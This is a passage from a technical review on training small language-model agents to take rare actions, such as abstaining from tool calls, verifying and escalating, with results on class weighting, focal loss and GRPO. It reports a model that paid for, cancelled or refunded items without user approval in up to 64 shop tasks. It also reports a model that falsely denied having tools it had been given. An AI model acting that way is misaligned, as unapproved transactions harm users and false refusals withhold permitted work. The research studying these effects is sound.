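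The encoder got much worse once the share of positive reports fell below 5 per cent, and neither model could detect them at 2 per cent. The encoder's best result at 14.4 per cent came from a loss that gave extra weight to the positive class. The whole dataset had 1,000 reports, so a 2 per cent share means at most 20 positive examples. Repeating them would not have added any new kinds of urgent finding.

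The study can't show whether the models failed because positive reports were a small share of the data or because there were few of them, since both fell together. Someone could test this by keeping 20 positive reports and discarding negative ones until the classes were equal. If detection recovered, the low share would have been the problem. When positive cases are hard to collect, Fukui and colleagues suggest prompting a decoder with a few examples, because this requires no training.

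### Teaching a model to make no call

Several studies have added examples in which the model should make no tool call. A tool-calling model receives a request and a list of tools. If no tool fits, or the request leaves out a detail that the tool needs, the model should reply in words. Public training sets contain far more examples of calling a tool than of making no call. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model makes the right call when a tool fits and, in a group of tests called irrelevance, whether it makes no call when none does.

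In *Hammer*, an early attempt, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a public set of 60,000 tool-calling examples made small models better at choosing functions but could make them worse at detecting when none was suitable. They made no-call examples from 7,500 of these by removing the correct function from the list and changing the answer to an empty list. They then added them to the original 60,000, so that no-call examples made up 11 per cent of the data.

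They chose that number after an experiment with a model of 1.5 billion weights. Each training set had 10,000 examples, with a different proportion of no-call examples. As the proportion rose, the model got better at abstaining and worse at calling, and the overall score was highest at about 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues warn that the best proportion may differ for other models and datasets. A higher proportion would also score better on a benchmark with more unanswerable requests.

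A year later, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) found in *When2Call* that the wrong training examples can make a model too cautious. They first trained on tool lists randomly paired with unrelated instructions. The 4-billion-parameter model did better on their test of when to call a tool, but it called tools too rarely.

They also used a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to write more realistic examples. To get requests that no tool could satisfy, they gave the model a tool's description and asked for a related question that the tool couldn't answer. To get requests that should lead to a follow-up question, they picked a required detail and had the model rewrite the request without it. In a manual check of a sample, 92 per cent of the questions and 94 per cent of the answers were acceptable. The training set had 2,000 examples each of calling a tool, asking for a detail and saying that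 the request was impossible. The table shows how these examples affected the scores on the Berkeley tests.

| Model and training | Correct calls | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary tool-calling data | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, with the new examples added | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference training on the new examples | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, ordinary tool-calling data | 62.2% | 36.3% |
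| 8B, with the new examples added | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, preference training on the new examples | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Adding the examples to supervised fine-tuning improved abstention by about 25 points but lowered scores on calls by about 5 or 6 points. The best mix had two calling examples for every example of asking or declining, a much higher share of no-call examples than in *Hammer*. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour a good answer over a bad one, lowered scores on calls by less. Its data also included pairs in which both answers called a tool but one call was faulty, so the model was still trained on correct calls.

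Making no call also covers several actions. The model can ask for a detail, say that it can't help or make up an answer, and the Berkeley irrelevance test accepts all three. Ross and colleagues found that some models that were often right to make no call still gave the wrong kind of reply. Their test scores each kind of reply separately, so a model can't do well by inventing answers.

The trade-off was far worse in a very small model. *HobbyLM* (Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026) describes a model with 500 million weights that Ganesan trained from scratch. After training on single tool calls, it abstained correctly in 15.3 per cent of cases and got 22.7 per cent of simple required calls right. When recorded multi-turn conversations made up 21 per cent of the training data, correct abstention rose to 90.7 per cent, but accuracy on simple required calls fell to 0.7 per cent, or one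 case in 150. With conversations alone, correct abstention was 95.3 per cent and accuracy on simple required calls was zero.

The conversations contained summaries in ordinary prose, and the paper suggests that the model learned from them that its reply is usually text. It hadn't learned to tell a suitable tool from an unsuitable one. Judged by the abstention score alone, this would have looked like a great success. In actual use, whenever the model has tools, Ganesan starts its reply with the opening bracket of a tool call, which forces it to call one.

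### What a no-call example teaches

These failures suggest that what a model learns depends on the situations in its no-call examples as well as on their number. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested this in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, on several versions of one dataset. The data combined about 6,000 examples from a simulated office (about 3,000 tasks, each solved in two ways) with 15,000 public tool-use examples.

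In the first version, about 780 examples from one public source contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". After training on this version, the model answered 374 of the 400 simplest Berkeley requests without calling a tool. In 255 of those answers, it denied having access to a tool it had just received. Yet it succeeded on over 99 per cent of tasks like those in its training data, so only an outside benchmark revealed the problem.

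Kovalenko and Redchych filtered out the refusals and limited the number of public examples that opened without a call. This restored calling but made the model worse at abstaining than it had been before fine-tuning, because the filter had also removed examples of appropriate declining. They then tried two ways to put such examples back. In one, they removed the necessary tool from about 300 office tasks, so the model had to say what was missing. In the other, they offered tools that were on the same topic as the request but couldn't do the job. They gave 6,000 such requests to the original model, kept the ones it declined, and used 1,500 of its answers to those as training targets.

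| Training data | Correct calls | Correct abstentions | Unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.0% | 88.8% | 7 |
| With the refusal phrases | 31.4% | 95.8% | 37 |
| Refusals filtered out | 84.8% | 75.0% | 24 |
| Filtered, plus missing-tool examples | 87.0% | 75.0% | 42 |
| Filtered, plus near-miss examples | 86.7% | 89.6% | 64 |

The missing-tool examples did not improve abstention on the Berkeley irrelevance test, where the model always has a tool with a plausible name. In a typical mistake, a user asked for an external rate of return and the model called a tool that calculates the internal one. The near-miss examples, which covered this kind of situation, restored abstention to the original model's level.

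*Hammer* also removed the right tool from examples, and there a larger share of such examples did improve abstention. The two results may differ because *Hammer* altered examples from a large public collection, while Kovalenko and Redchych altered a few hundred tasks from a single simulated office with 18 tools. Their missing-tool examples still helped the model avoid replying to people who had never written, raising its success on unfamiliar office tasks of this kind from 19 to 58 per cent.

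The last column of the table shows a side effect on another rare action, asking for confirmation. In 547 tasks at a simulated online shop, whose tools the model had never seen in training, the near-miss examples raised the number of times it paid for, cancelled or refunded something without the user's approval from 24 to 64. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that contrasting tools that fit with tools that don't made the model quicker to call a suitable tool without asking first. They trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

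Smaller models can generalise even more crudely. When Kovalenko and Redchych trained Falcon3-3B with the missing-tool examples, its tool calls per shop task fell from 6.2 to 0.01, and its success rate fell from 35.4 to 17.4 per cent. Similarly, if all the new verify examples for a search controller come from long tasks, the controller may learn to verify whenever a task is long, possibly in place of another rare action, such as reformulating a query.

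### Variety in synthetic examples

Language models tend to repeat the same few examples, so a large synthetic dataset may contain little variety. In one widely used dataset, for instance, the US dollar dominates the examples that need a currency (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026, *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*).

Their method writes the tool call first and then a matching request. A language model proposes several candidates for each request, and a program scores how much each would add to the variety of the set in wording, grammar and meaning. Another check removes unrealistic requests and ones that don't match the call. The best candidates join the dataset, and the instructions for the next round take account of the scores. To build the list of available tools, a strong language model removes other tools that could also answer the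 request, and the method then picks closely related ones from the rest. The no-call examples include vague requests and requests that leave out a required detail.

Greenstein and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,793 of these examples and compared it with versions trained on equally large samples from two public datasets, ToolACE and APIGen. Their version scored 85.2 per cent on the Berkeley tests, against 77.8 and 77.1. Since the number of examples was the same, the difference came from their content, but the datasets differed in the kinds of request and the choice of distracting tools as well as in variety.

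However, the gain was in making calls. On the irrelevance test, their version scored 92.9 per cent, slightly below the 95.4 and 97.5 per cent of the others. High scores on this test didn't carry over to other no-call cases. The ToolACE version abstained correctly in only 28.5 per cent of those in APIGen and 40.5 per cent of those in the new dataset. A developer who generates no-call examples therefore needs to test on several kinds of no-call case, including some that the generator didn't produce.

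### The price in precision

Raising a class's share in training usually produces more false alarms, and a balanced test set can hide them. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a model with 1.2 billion weights to decide which papers to include in a review of research on AI in computer science education. They enriched the training set so that 121 of its 315 abstracts (38.4 per cent) belonged in the review, and similarly enriched the test set of 56 abstracts. They then ran the model on the remaining 8,277 papers, of which only 34 (0.4 per cent) belonged.

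| | Enriched test set | Remaining papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that belonged in the review | 17 | 34 |
| Found by the model | 16 | 31 |
| Recall | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| Other papers | 39 | 8,243 |
| False alarms | 2 (5.1%) | about 1,123 (13.6%) |
| Precision | 88.9% | 2.7% |

Recall barely changed, but precision fell sharply, mainly because an enriched test set overstates it. Even if the false alarm rate had stayed at 5.1 per cent, precision would have been about 7 per cent. The rise in the false alarm rate to 13.6 per cent lowered precision further, but that rise may not be real, because the 5.1 per cent came from only 39 papers. A model with a true rate of 13.6 per cent would raise two or fewer false alarms in 39 papers about 8 per cent of the time.

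The 0.4 per cent figure is partly a result of the enrichment. Yamoah and colleagues put 138 of the 172 qualifying papers into the training and test sets, which left few for the final run. About 2 per cent of papers in the whole collection qualified. With the same recall and false alarm rate, precision on the whole collection would be about 12 per cent.

This tradeoff may be worthwhile for a literature review, where a person would read about 1,150 abstracts instead of 8,277 and miss three relevant papers. A controller with the same false alarm rate would run about 1.5 unnecessary checks per eleven-step task. Whether that is acceptable depends on the resources each check uses.

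The false alarms follow from what the model learned about how common each answer is. In the training set, the odds that a paper belonged in the review were 121 to 194, or about 0.62. Among the remaining papers they were 34 to 8,243, or about 0.004, which is 151 times lower. In terms of odds, the earlier correction for a known change in a class's frequency is

$$\text{real odds} = \text{model's odds} \times \frac{\pi_{real}/(1-\pi_{real})}{\pi_{train}/(1-\pi_{train})}$$

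where $\pi_{train}$ and $\pi_{real}$ are the class's shares in training and in real use. If the screener thinks a paper is as likely as not to belong, the real probability is only about 0.7 per cent. For a real probability of 50 per cent, the model's own figure would have to be 99.3 per cent. The formula needs reasonably accurate probabilities, which a model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples may not provide.

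### How far to raise the share

The same formula tells a developer how much oversampling a given goal requires. Including each verify example *k* times multiplies the odds of verify in the training data by *k*, so a model that learns the new proportions perfectly will also multiply its odds by *k* in every situation. Under greedy decoding between verifying and not verifying, it will then verify whenever the real probability is above

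$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

This is the threshold when a missed check is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary one. If a missed check is 20 times as bad, the developer should include each of the 158 verify examples 20 times, which makes verify 19.5 per cent of the data. Making verify half of the data would take about 82 copies of each example, which is right only if one missed check is as bad as 82 unnecessary ones. Many developers balance their classes without meaning to make that judgement.

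In the earlier invented example of 10,000 decisions, five copies of each verify example would lower the threshold to 17 per cent, and ten copies would lower it to 9 per cent. Five copies would give the same recall and precision as the earlier rule of verifying at a probability of at least 25 per cent, and ten copies would give the same as the 5 per cent rule. Neither rule needed retraining.

Changing the data is therefore worth the extra trouble only if it also makes the model better at recognising the right situations, either because the signal is steadier or because the new examples show it something it hadn't seen. A developer can check this by comparing the AUROC for verify before and after the change, on test data with natural proportions. If recall has risen but the AUROC hasn't, the new data has probably only moved the threshold.

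## Changing the loss, the reward or the model

A developer can also keep the training data as it is and change how training uses it, or have something other than the main model make the rare decision. Changes to the loss are the easiest to try, since they take a few lines of code and no new examples.

### Class weighting

Class weighting multiplies the loss on each example by a number that depends on its class. For a model that writes its answer as text, Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, give the loss over a batch of examples as

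$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} W_{i,t}\,\log p_{i,t}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the correct answer to example *i*, $p_{i,t}$ is the probability the model gives to token *t* of that answer, and $W_{i,t}$ is the token's weight. Ordinary cross-entropy sets every weight to 1. Class weighting sets

$$W_{i,t} = \frac{|C|\;n_{c_i}^{-k}}{\sum_{j \in C} n_j^{-k}}$$

where $n_{c_i}$ is the training count of the example's class, $|C|$ is the number of classes and *k* sets the strength. At *k* = 0 all the weights are 1, and at *k* = 1 they are inversely proportional to the counts.

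The search controller's training data has about 5,300 search examples and 158 verify examples, so at *k* = 1 a verify example counts 33 times as much as a search example. At *k* = 0.25, the value Park and colleagues chose, it counts 2.4 times as much. If the model gives "verify" a probability of 2 per cent when it is the correct action, the loss on that token is 3.9. After weighting, this is equivalent to a loss of about 130 on a search example at *k* = 1 and about 9 at *k* = 0.25.

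On average, giving an example a weight of *w* has the same effect on the loss as including *w* copies of it, so weighting moves the decision threshold just as oversampling does. When there are only two actions to choose from, a weight of 2.4 lowers the threshold for verifying to 29 per cent, and a weight of 33 lowers it to 3 per cent.

With Adam, a model may learn a rare action faster from duplicated examples than from a higher class weight. Adam divides a parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, and a class weight of ten multiplies both by ten, so a matrix entry that responds only to verify examples would move no faster. Including ten copies of each verify example puts the action in far more batches, which raises the entry's speed from 0.30 to about 0.70 in the earlier rough calculation. In practice, all the actions share the LoRA matrices, so class weighting still affects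 them by increasing verify's influence on the direction of each update.

The formula also multiplies the loss on every token of a rare example, including tokens unrelated to the choice of action. In the earlier example of a 50-token JSON output, the action name supplied 3.9 of a total loss of about 23, or 17 per cent. A class weight of ten leaves that share unchanged, because it also multiplies the loss on the braces, field names and free text by ten. Applying the weight only to the action name raises its share to about 67 per cent. This requires locating the action name in each output, which is easy when the format is fixed.

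When Park and colleagues trained a model to write a list of objects in JSON, they applied the class weights to each object's label and coordinates but not to the surrounding structure. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which extracts coded information about patients' views from text, gives each example a single weight set by its rarest code, so any common codes in that example also get the extra weight.

### Weights that fade in long training

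Class weights can lose their effect if training continues long enough. Byrd and Lipton tried weight ratios of up to 256 to 1 on several kinds of network and data in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough epochs, most of the weighted models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

A large network can learn to get every training example right. Its loss on each example then approaches zero, so multiplying that loss by a weight of ten makes little difference. If the model gives the correct action a probability of 0.999, the loss is 0.001 without the weight and 0.01 with it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory behind this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

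In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored some of the effect of class weighting, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The influence of a class weight therefore depended on the strength of the L2 penalty, a seemingly unrelated setting.

Fading is probably a minor problem for the search controllers, which trained for only two epochs. The weights also keep their effect for longer if verify and search examples have nearly identical inputs, because the model can't get them all right without memorising small details. But a class weight that works well in a two-epoch run may not work the same way in a run of 20.

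### Focal loss

Focal loss sets each token's weight from the model's current probability for that token, without using the class counts:

$$W_{i,t} = (1 - p_{i,t})^{\gamma}$$

Tokens that the model already predicts with confidence add almost nothing to the loss. With *γ* = 2, the loss on a token with a probability of 0.9 falls from 0.105 to 0.001, while a token with a probability of 0.02 keeps 96 per cent of its loss of 3.9. In the 50-token example, the formatting tokens add almost no loss, the free text adds less than before, and the action name's share of the loss rises from 17 to about 33 per cent.

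*Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT* (2026) used focal loss for this purpose when fine-tuning a model to translate into Q'eqchi', a Mayan language. Under cross-entropy, the gradient had come mostly from common words that the model already predicted well, rather than from the rare suffixes it still had to learn.

Focal loss has less effect on which action the model chooses. If verify is correct 30 per cent of the time and search is correct the rest of the time, focal loss with *γ* = 2 is lowest when the model gives verify a probability of about 42 per cent, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at 30 per cent. Greedy decoding still searches every time, because minimising focal loss in a choice between two actions never moves a probability across 50 per cent. Focal loss can help a model that hasn't finished learning, but it can't replace a lower threshold for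 choosing verify. It also makes the probabilities less accurate, so a threshold calculated from the harm each type of error causes would need adjusting.

Rege Cambrin, Gallipoli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy Optimization*, added focal loss and similar losses to cross-entropy when fine-tuning models of 3 to 7 billion weights on maths problems and multiple-choice questions. They applied the added loss only to the answer tokens, to avoid emphasising rare words in the question. With a loss suited to each task, the number of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 42 per cent. The choice of loss can therefore matter a great deal in fine-tuning, but the study did not measure performance on rare answers.

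### Losses and sampling compared on rare species

Park and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of these methods, although their task is very different from next-action prediction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, to name the species in a photograph without a list to choose from. One dataset covers 36 species of squirrel and another covers 62 species of damselfly, and both have between 4,000 and 5,000 training images. A third covers 200 kinds of bird, and a fourth requires the model to find and name agricultural pests.

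The table gives the results of supervised fine-tuning. Rare species are those with fewer than 20 training images, or fewer than five in the bird data. The figures are accuracy percentages, except for pests, where they are F1 scores.

| Training method | Squirrels: rare | Squirrels: all | Damselflies: rare | Damselflies: all | Birds: rare | Pests: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.9 | 57.4 | 43.5 | 57.0 | 65.8 | 23.8 |
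| Focal loss | 45.2 | 61.1 | 44.9 | 57.0 | 68.3 | 31.1 |
| Class weighting | 45.2 | 61.1 | 44.9 | 59.1 | 69.2 | 28.4 |
| Balanced sampling | 54.8 | 65.7 | 43.5 | 54.3 | 73.9 | 37.3 |

Balanced sampling picks a species at random and then one of its images, so every species appears equally often. It was the best method for rare squirrels, birds and pests. On damselflies, it did not improve results for rare species and lowered overall accuracy by 2.7 points.

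Some of these differences are tiny. The squirrel percentages are consistent with a test set of 42 images of rare species, of which the models got 18, 19, 19 and 23 right. If so, focal loss and class weighting each got one more image right than cross-entropy, and the same is true for damselflies. Balanced sampling also gained on birds and pests, which makes its lead more convincing than the squirrel result alone would.

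The comparison also favours balanced sampling, because Park and colleagues used class weighting at a quarter of its full strength. The most common squirrel species has 91 times as many training images as the rarest. Balanced sampling removes this imbalance completely, while their class weights offset it by a factor of only about three. Stronger weights might have improved the results, or might have reduced accuracy on the common species.

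### When a stronger weight makes things worse

*Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (Motger, Catot and Oriol, 2026) shows that class weighting can go badly wrong. The researchers gave each review sentence up to three labels from a set of eight emotions and a neutral class. Their models were encoders that gave a probability for each label. The best single model, trained with no correction, never predicted fear, anger or surprise, which had 24, 27 and 54 examples among the 1,090 sentences.

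Motger and colleagues then tried several corrections on this model and on nine separate yes/no models, one per label. The table shows averages over ten rounds of training and testing.

| Correction | Single model: precision | Single model: recall | Single model: macro-F1 | Nine yes/no models: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.410 | 0.390 | 0.387 | 0.450 |
| Positive weighting | 0.242 | 0.527 | 0.303 | 0.359 |
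| Class weighting | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.185 | 0.345 |
| Focal loss | 0.396 | 0.728 | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| 100 synthetic reviews per label | 0.614 | 0.551 | 0.560 | 0.483 |
| Synthetic reviews and positive weighting | 0.566 | 0.698 | 0.591 | 0.510 |
| Synthetic reviews and focal loss | 0.504 | 0.756 | 0.582 | 0.530 |

Positive weighting multiplies the loss by the ratio of absent to present cases, but only on examples where the label is present. The ratio for the fear label is about 44, so a perfectly trained model would assign that label whenever its real probability was above roughly 2 per cent. Consistent with this, the single model assigned the maximum of three labels to most sentences, and its precision fell sharply.

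The method Motger and colleagues call class weighting multiplies a label's loss by the same factor whether the label is present or absent. This leaves the threshold for each label at 50 per cent, so it can't correct the imbalance between present and absent cases. It does make fear count about 15 times as much as joy in the total loss, but fear is absent in 98 per cent of cases, so most of the extra weight probably went into training the model to predict its absence.

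Focal loss, which Motger and colleagues combined with class weights, was the only change of loss that improved the single model. However, micro-F1 fell from 0.697 to 0.553, so the model made many more mistakes on the common emotions.

The ranking of the losses changed once the training data included synthetic reviews. Positive weighting, which had lowered macro-F1 when used alone, then gave the single model's best result, although focal loss was close enough that the difference could be chance. For the nine yes/no models, focal loss worked best with the synthetic reviews. The best loss on the original data may therefore not be the best after adding examples. Kanervisto and colleagues found that neither class weighting nor undersampling helped their Minecraft agents.

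### Why reinforcement learning can miss a rare action

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the correct action. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common version for language models. It samples a group of *G* answers to the same question, gives each a reward $r_i$, and calculates each answer's advantage:

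$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a correct action earns 1 and any other earns 0. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one in a group of 16, and an advantage of 1 if eight of the 16 are correct. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success strongly. The paper warns that some of this reinforcement can be spurious, because a model sometimes reaches the right answer without sound reasoning, and GRPO reinforces those answers just as strongly.

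If the model never samples the correct action, every reward in the group is 0, and so is every advantage. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the gradient then vanishes, except for a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The same happens if every answer in the group is correct.

With groups of eight samples, a model that gives verify a probability of 3 per cent will produce no verification in 78 per cent of the groups where verify is correct. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, one pass through the search controller's 158 verify examples would yield about one group with any signal. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen an action the model sometimes takes, but it can't reliably introduce one the model almost never takes.

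GRPO can also remove a rare action. If verify is correct 30 per cent of the time in some situation, a model that always searches earns an average reward of 0.7, and verifying lowers that average. Supervised fine-tuning would leave the probability of verify at 30 per cent, where lowering the decision threshold can still recover it, but GRPO pushes that probability towards zero.

In GRPO, a larger reward for correct verifications has no effect when the reward is all or nothing. If a correct verification earns 5 instead of 1, each answer's difference from the mean reward and the standard deviation both grow fivefold, so their ratio, the advantage, stays the same. A developer has to apply the extra weight after calculating the advantage.

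### Rescaling the advantages

TARS, the method that Park and colleagues propose, multiplies the advantages for classes that are both rare and poorly learned. Before reinforcement learning starts, it runs the fine-tuned model over the training data and records the error rate $err_c$ on each class. The class's score is

$$t_c = \left(\frac{\bar{n}}{n_c} \times err_c\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $n_c$ is the class's training count and $\bar{n}$ is the average count over all classes. The exponent *γ* was 0.75 for naming species, which offsets the difference in frequency only partly. TARS divides each score by the median score, and the result becomes the multiplier if it is above 1. Otherwise the multiplier is 1, so common classes keep their normal signal.

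The squirrel dataset has an average of 139 images per species. A species with ten images and an error rate of 50 per cent has a score of (13.9 × 0.5)^0.75, or 4.3. If the median score is 1, training multiplies that species' advantages by 4.3. A species with 139 images and an error rate of 40 per cent has a score of 0.5, but its multiplier stays at 1. When Park and colleagues also let multipliers fall below 1, accuracy dropped on both common and rare species.

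The table compares plain GRPO, GRPO with balanced sampling and TARS, all starting from the same model trained with cross-entropy. Each cell gives the result for rare species, then for all species.

| Reinforcement learning | Squirrels | Damselflies | Birds | Pests (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 / 57.4 | 43.5 / 57.0 | 65.8 / 78.2 | 23.8 / 48.9 |
| Plain GRPO | 42.1 / 59.3 | 43.0 / 57.0 | 67.9 / 79.2 | 23.5 / 49.8 |
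| GRPO with balanced sampling | 52.4 / 62.0 | 47.8 / 57.5 | 71.3 / 79.3 | 31.2 / 49.6 |
| TARS | 48.4 / 62.7 | 46.4 / 59.0 | 70.7 / 79.9 | 27.7 / 50.7 |

Plain GRPO improved accuracy on rare species only in the bird data. With a newer model of 8 billion weights, it lowered accuracy on rare squirrels from 52.4 to 45.2 per cent while raising overall accuracy slightly. TARS did better than plain GRPO on rare species in all four datasets. Balanced sampling did better than TARS on rare species in all four, but TARS had the higher overall score in each.

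Combining both kinds of correction, balanced sampling and then TARS, gave the highest score on rare squirrels, 60.3 per cent. Plain GRPO after balanced sampling reached 53.2 per cent. On rare damselflies, the combination reached 51.7 per cent, 8.2 points above its starting model.

The reinforcement learning results are averages over three runs, but with 42 test images, the gap between TARS and plain GRPO on rare squirrels is fewer than three images per run. Park and colleagues also chose the exponent by comparing results on the squirrel data, which may inflate the score on that dataset. The consistency of the results across datasets and starting models is better evidence than any single figure.

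TARS multiplies an existing signal, so it has no effect where that signal is zero. In the squirrel data, 59 per cent of the rare cases produced both correct and incorrect answers at the start, which gave the method a signal to amplify. A controller that almost never verifies would be a much worse starting point, and its developer would first have to raise the probability of verifying through supervised fine-tuning.

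*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) uses a version of GRPO that draws extra candidates from each class, discards uninformative groups, in which all the answers earned the same reward, and fills a fixed quota per class from the rest. On imbalanced data, drawing the extra candidates without regard to class made the model over-predict the most common class, and it collapsed on a set of hospital records.

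### More rare actions in an agent's training

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes the closest test of these ideas on a working agent, one that operates phones and computers. The agent often clicked when it should have asked the user, opened an app or pressed and held. Its developers added a stage of reinforcement learning on single steps, in which an action of the wrong type gets no reward and an action of the right type gets more if its details, such as the position of a click, are also right. For this stage they searched old recordings for typical errors and had agents collect new cases, which raised the share of less common actions in the data from 19.9 to about 40 per cent.

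| Action group | Reward before | Reward after | Reduction in missing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent actions | 88.3% | 92.3% | 34% |
| Less common actions | 71.5% | 77.9% | 22% |

The less common actions gained 6.4 points. The frequent ones gained 4.0, even though their share of the data had fallen. The gap between the groups narrowed from 16.8 to 14.4 points, but the frequent actions gained a larger fraction of the reward they had been missing.

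This comparison is between the model before and after the whole stage, which also introduced a new reward, new examples of other errors and limits on the length of the model's reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rebalancing. A run with the same reward and the original proportions would show how much the extra rare examples contributed. The figures still suggest that a developer can double the share of less common actions without making the model worse at the frequent ones.

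In a later stage, which trains on whole tasks, the developers handle missing signals by putting tasks that the agent always fails into a monitoring pool, where the agent tries them only occasionally. When an attempt succeeds, the task moves to the main training pool. The same arrangement could keep situations that call for the verify action from using up most of the training budget before the model has begun to use it.

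### One controller or several

Another option is to change how the model chooses an action. Al-Maamari and colleagues compared seven yes/no controllers with a single seven-way controller, all built on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. The table gives fuller results for the yes/no controllers.

| Controller | Accuracy | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seven-way controller | 0.701 | 0.620 | 0.598 |
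| Seven yes/no controllers | – | 0.672 | 0.556 |
| Seven yes/no controllers, highest "yes" score wins | 0.537 | 0.428 | 0.405 |

The separate controllers were more cautious, with higher precision and lower recall. Splitting the decision makes the imbalance worse for a rare action. The data for the seven-way choice has one verify example for every 33 search examples, but the yes/no data for verify has one for every 82 examples of all other actions combined. In the yes/no decision, verify also needs a probability of 50 per cent to be chosen, while in the seven-way choice it can be chosen with less.

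Seven separate controllers may also all output "yes" or all output "no", so their outputs have to be combined. Picking the highest "yes" score cut accuracy by 16 points. Each controller had learned its probabilities from data with a different proportion of yes answers, so their scores were not on a common scale. Calibrating each controller on held-out data might fix this, but running seven models at every step would still take seven times the computation.

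Motger and colleagues found the opposite for emotions, where nine yes/no models had a higher macro-F1 than a single model for eight of the nine encoders they tried. The two results are compatible because their single model also made a separate yes/no decision for each label, with the same 50 per cent threshold, so splitting it up changed only the training. When exactly one action must be chosen, a single controller seems the better starting point.

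The single controller can write its action as text or pick a label through a classification head, an extra final layer with one output per action. With both Ministral and Granite, the classifier version had higher accuracy but lower macro-F1 than the text version. Macro-F1 may be lower because the new layer starts from random weights and has to learn each action from the training examples alone. A model that writes "verify" can draw on what it learned about the word in pretraining, which should help most with actions that have few examples. However, a classification head gives one probability per action, which makes thresholds easy to set.

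### A separate detector

A developer can also train a small, separate model for one critical action instead of splitting the whole decision. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes how Intercom did this for Fin, its customer service agent. Before Fin replies, a router decides whether to hand the customer to a person, offer to do so or let Fin answer. Intercom first used a large language model as the router, then fine-tuned smaller models on 100,000 examples that the large model had labeled. The smaller models reached 97 per cent accuracy.

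The final version is an encoder trained on 4 million examples. It predicts the decision, the reason for it and which of the business's rules apply. It handles about 90 per cent of cases, and a large language model handles the rest, mostly very long or complicated conversations. Yarullin reports that the encoder is more than 98 per cent accurate on the cases it handles and that adjusting its thresholds reduced missed escalations. Yarullin also reports that in a live trial the new router raised the share of resolved conversations and cut half a second from each decision.

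This is a company's account of its own product. It reports accuracy, but not the recall on each decision or the share of conversations that needed a person. If 3 per cent needed one, a router that never escalated would also be 97 per cent accurate. The account is stronger evidence that a separate detector is practical than that the detector catches the rare cases.

A separate detector has its own training data, class proportions and threshold, so a developer can tune it without changing the main controller. Most of its alarms may still be false when the action is rare. If verify makes up 1.2 per cent of steps, a detector that finds 80 per cent of those steps and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others has a precision of 16 per cent. That may be acceptable if an unnecessary check takes only a second.

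### A fixed rule

Sometimes ordinary code can decide when the action is needed. Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, trained agents to imitate human players, who gather materials and craft tools from them. Crafting takes a single action that a player needs only a few times per game. Each crafting action made up at most 0.03 per cent of the choices in its category, and in some cases less than 0.01 per cent.

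The agents learned some of these actions anyway. Whenever they had the materials for a wooden pickaxe, they gave crafting it a probability above 50 per cent, although that action made up only 0.01 per cent of the data. The network received a list of the items the player was carrying, so the cue was clear. But the agents often failed to place the crafting table they had made, and without it they couldn't make better tools.

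Kanervisto and colleagues then wrote the crafting steps into the program, and the scores of three separately trained agents rose by 30, 37 and 92 per cent. The script worked well because the game's rules fix which materials each tool requires, so code can check when crafting is possible.

Some rare actions in language model agents have equally definite triggers. If a company requires the customer's consent before a refund, code can block the refund tool until the customer has agreed, regardless of how likely the model is to ask. Code can also hand a conversation to a person whenever the customer presses a button to request one.

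Verification has no such trigger. A developer could make the search controller verify once before every finish, which would need no training. The teacher verified 158 times in 1,192 training trajectories, so the rule would produce about seven and a half times as many checks, most of them on answers that were already well supported. It would also check for earlier mistakes only at the end of the task, after the controller had built on them in its remaining steps.
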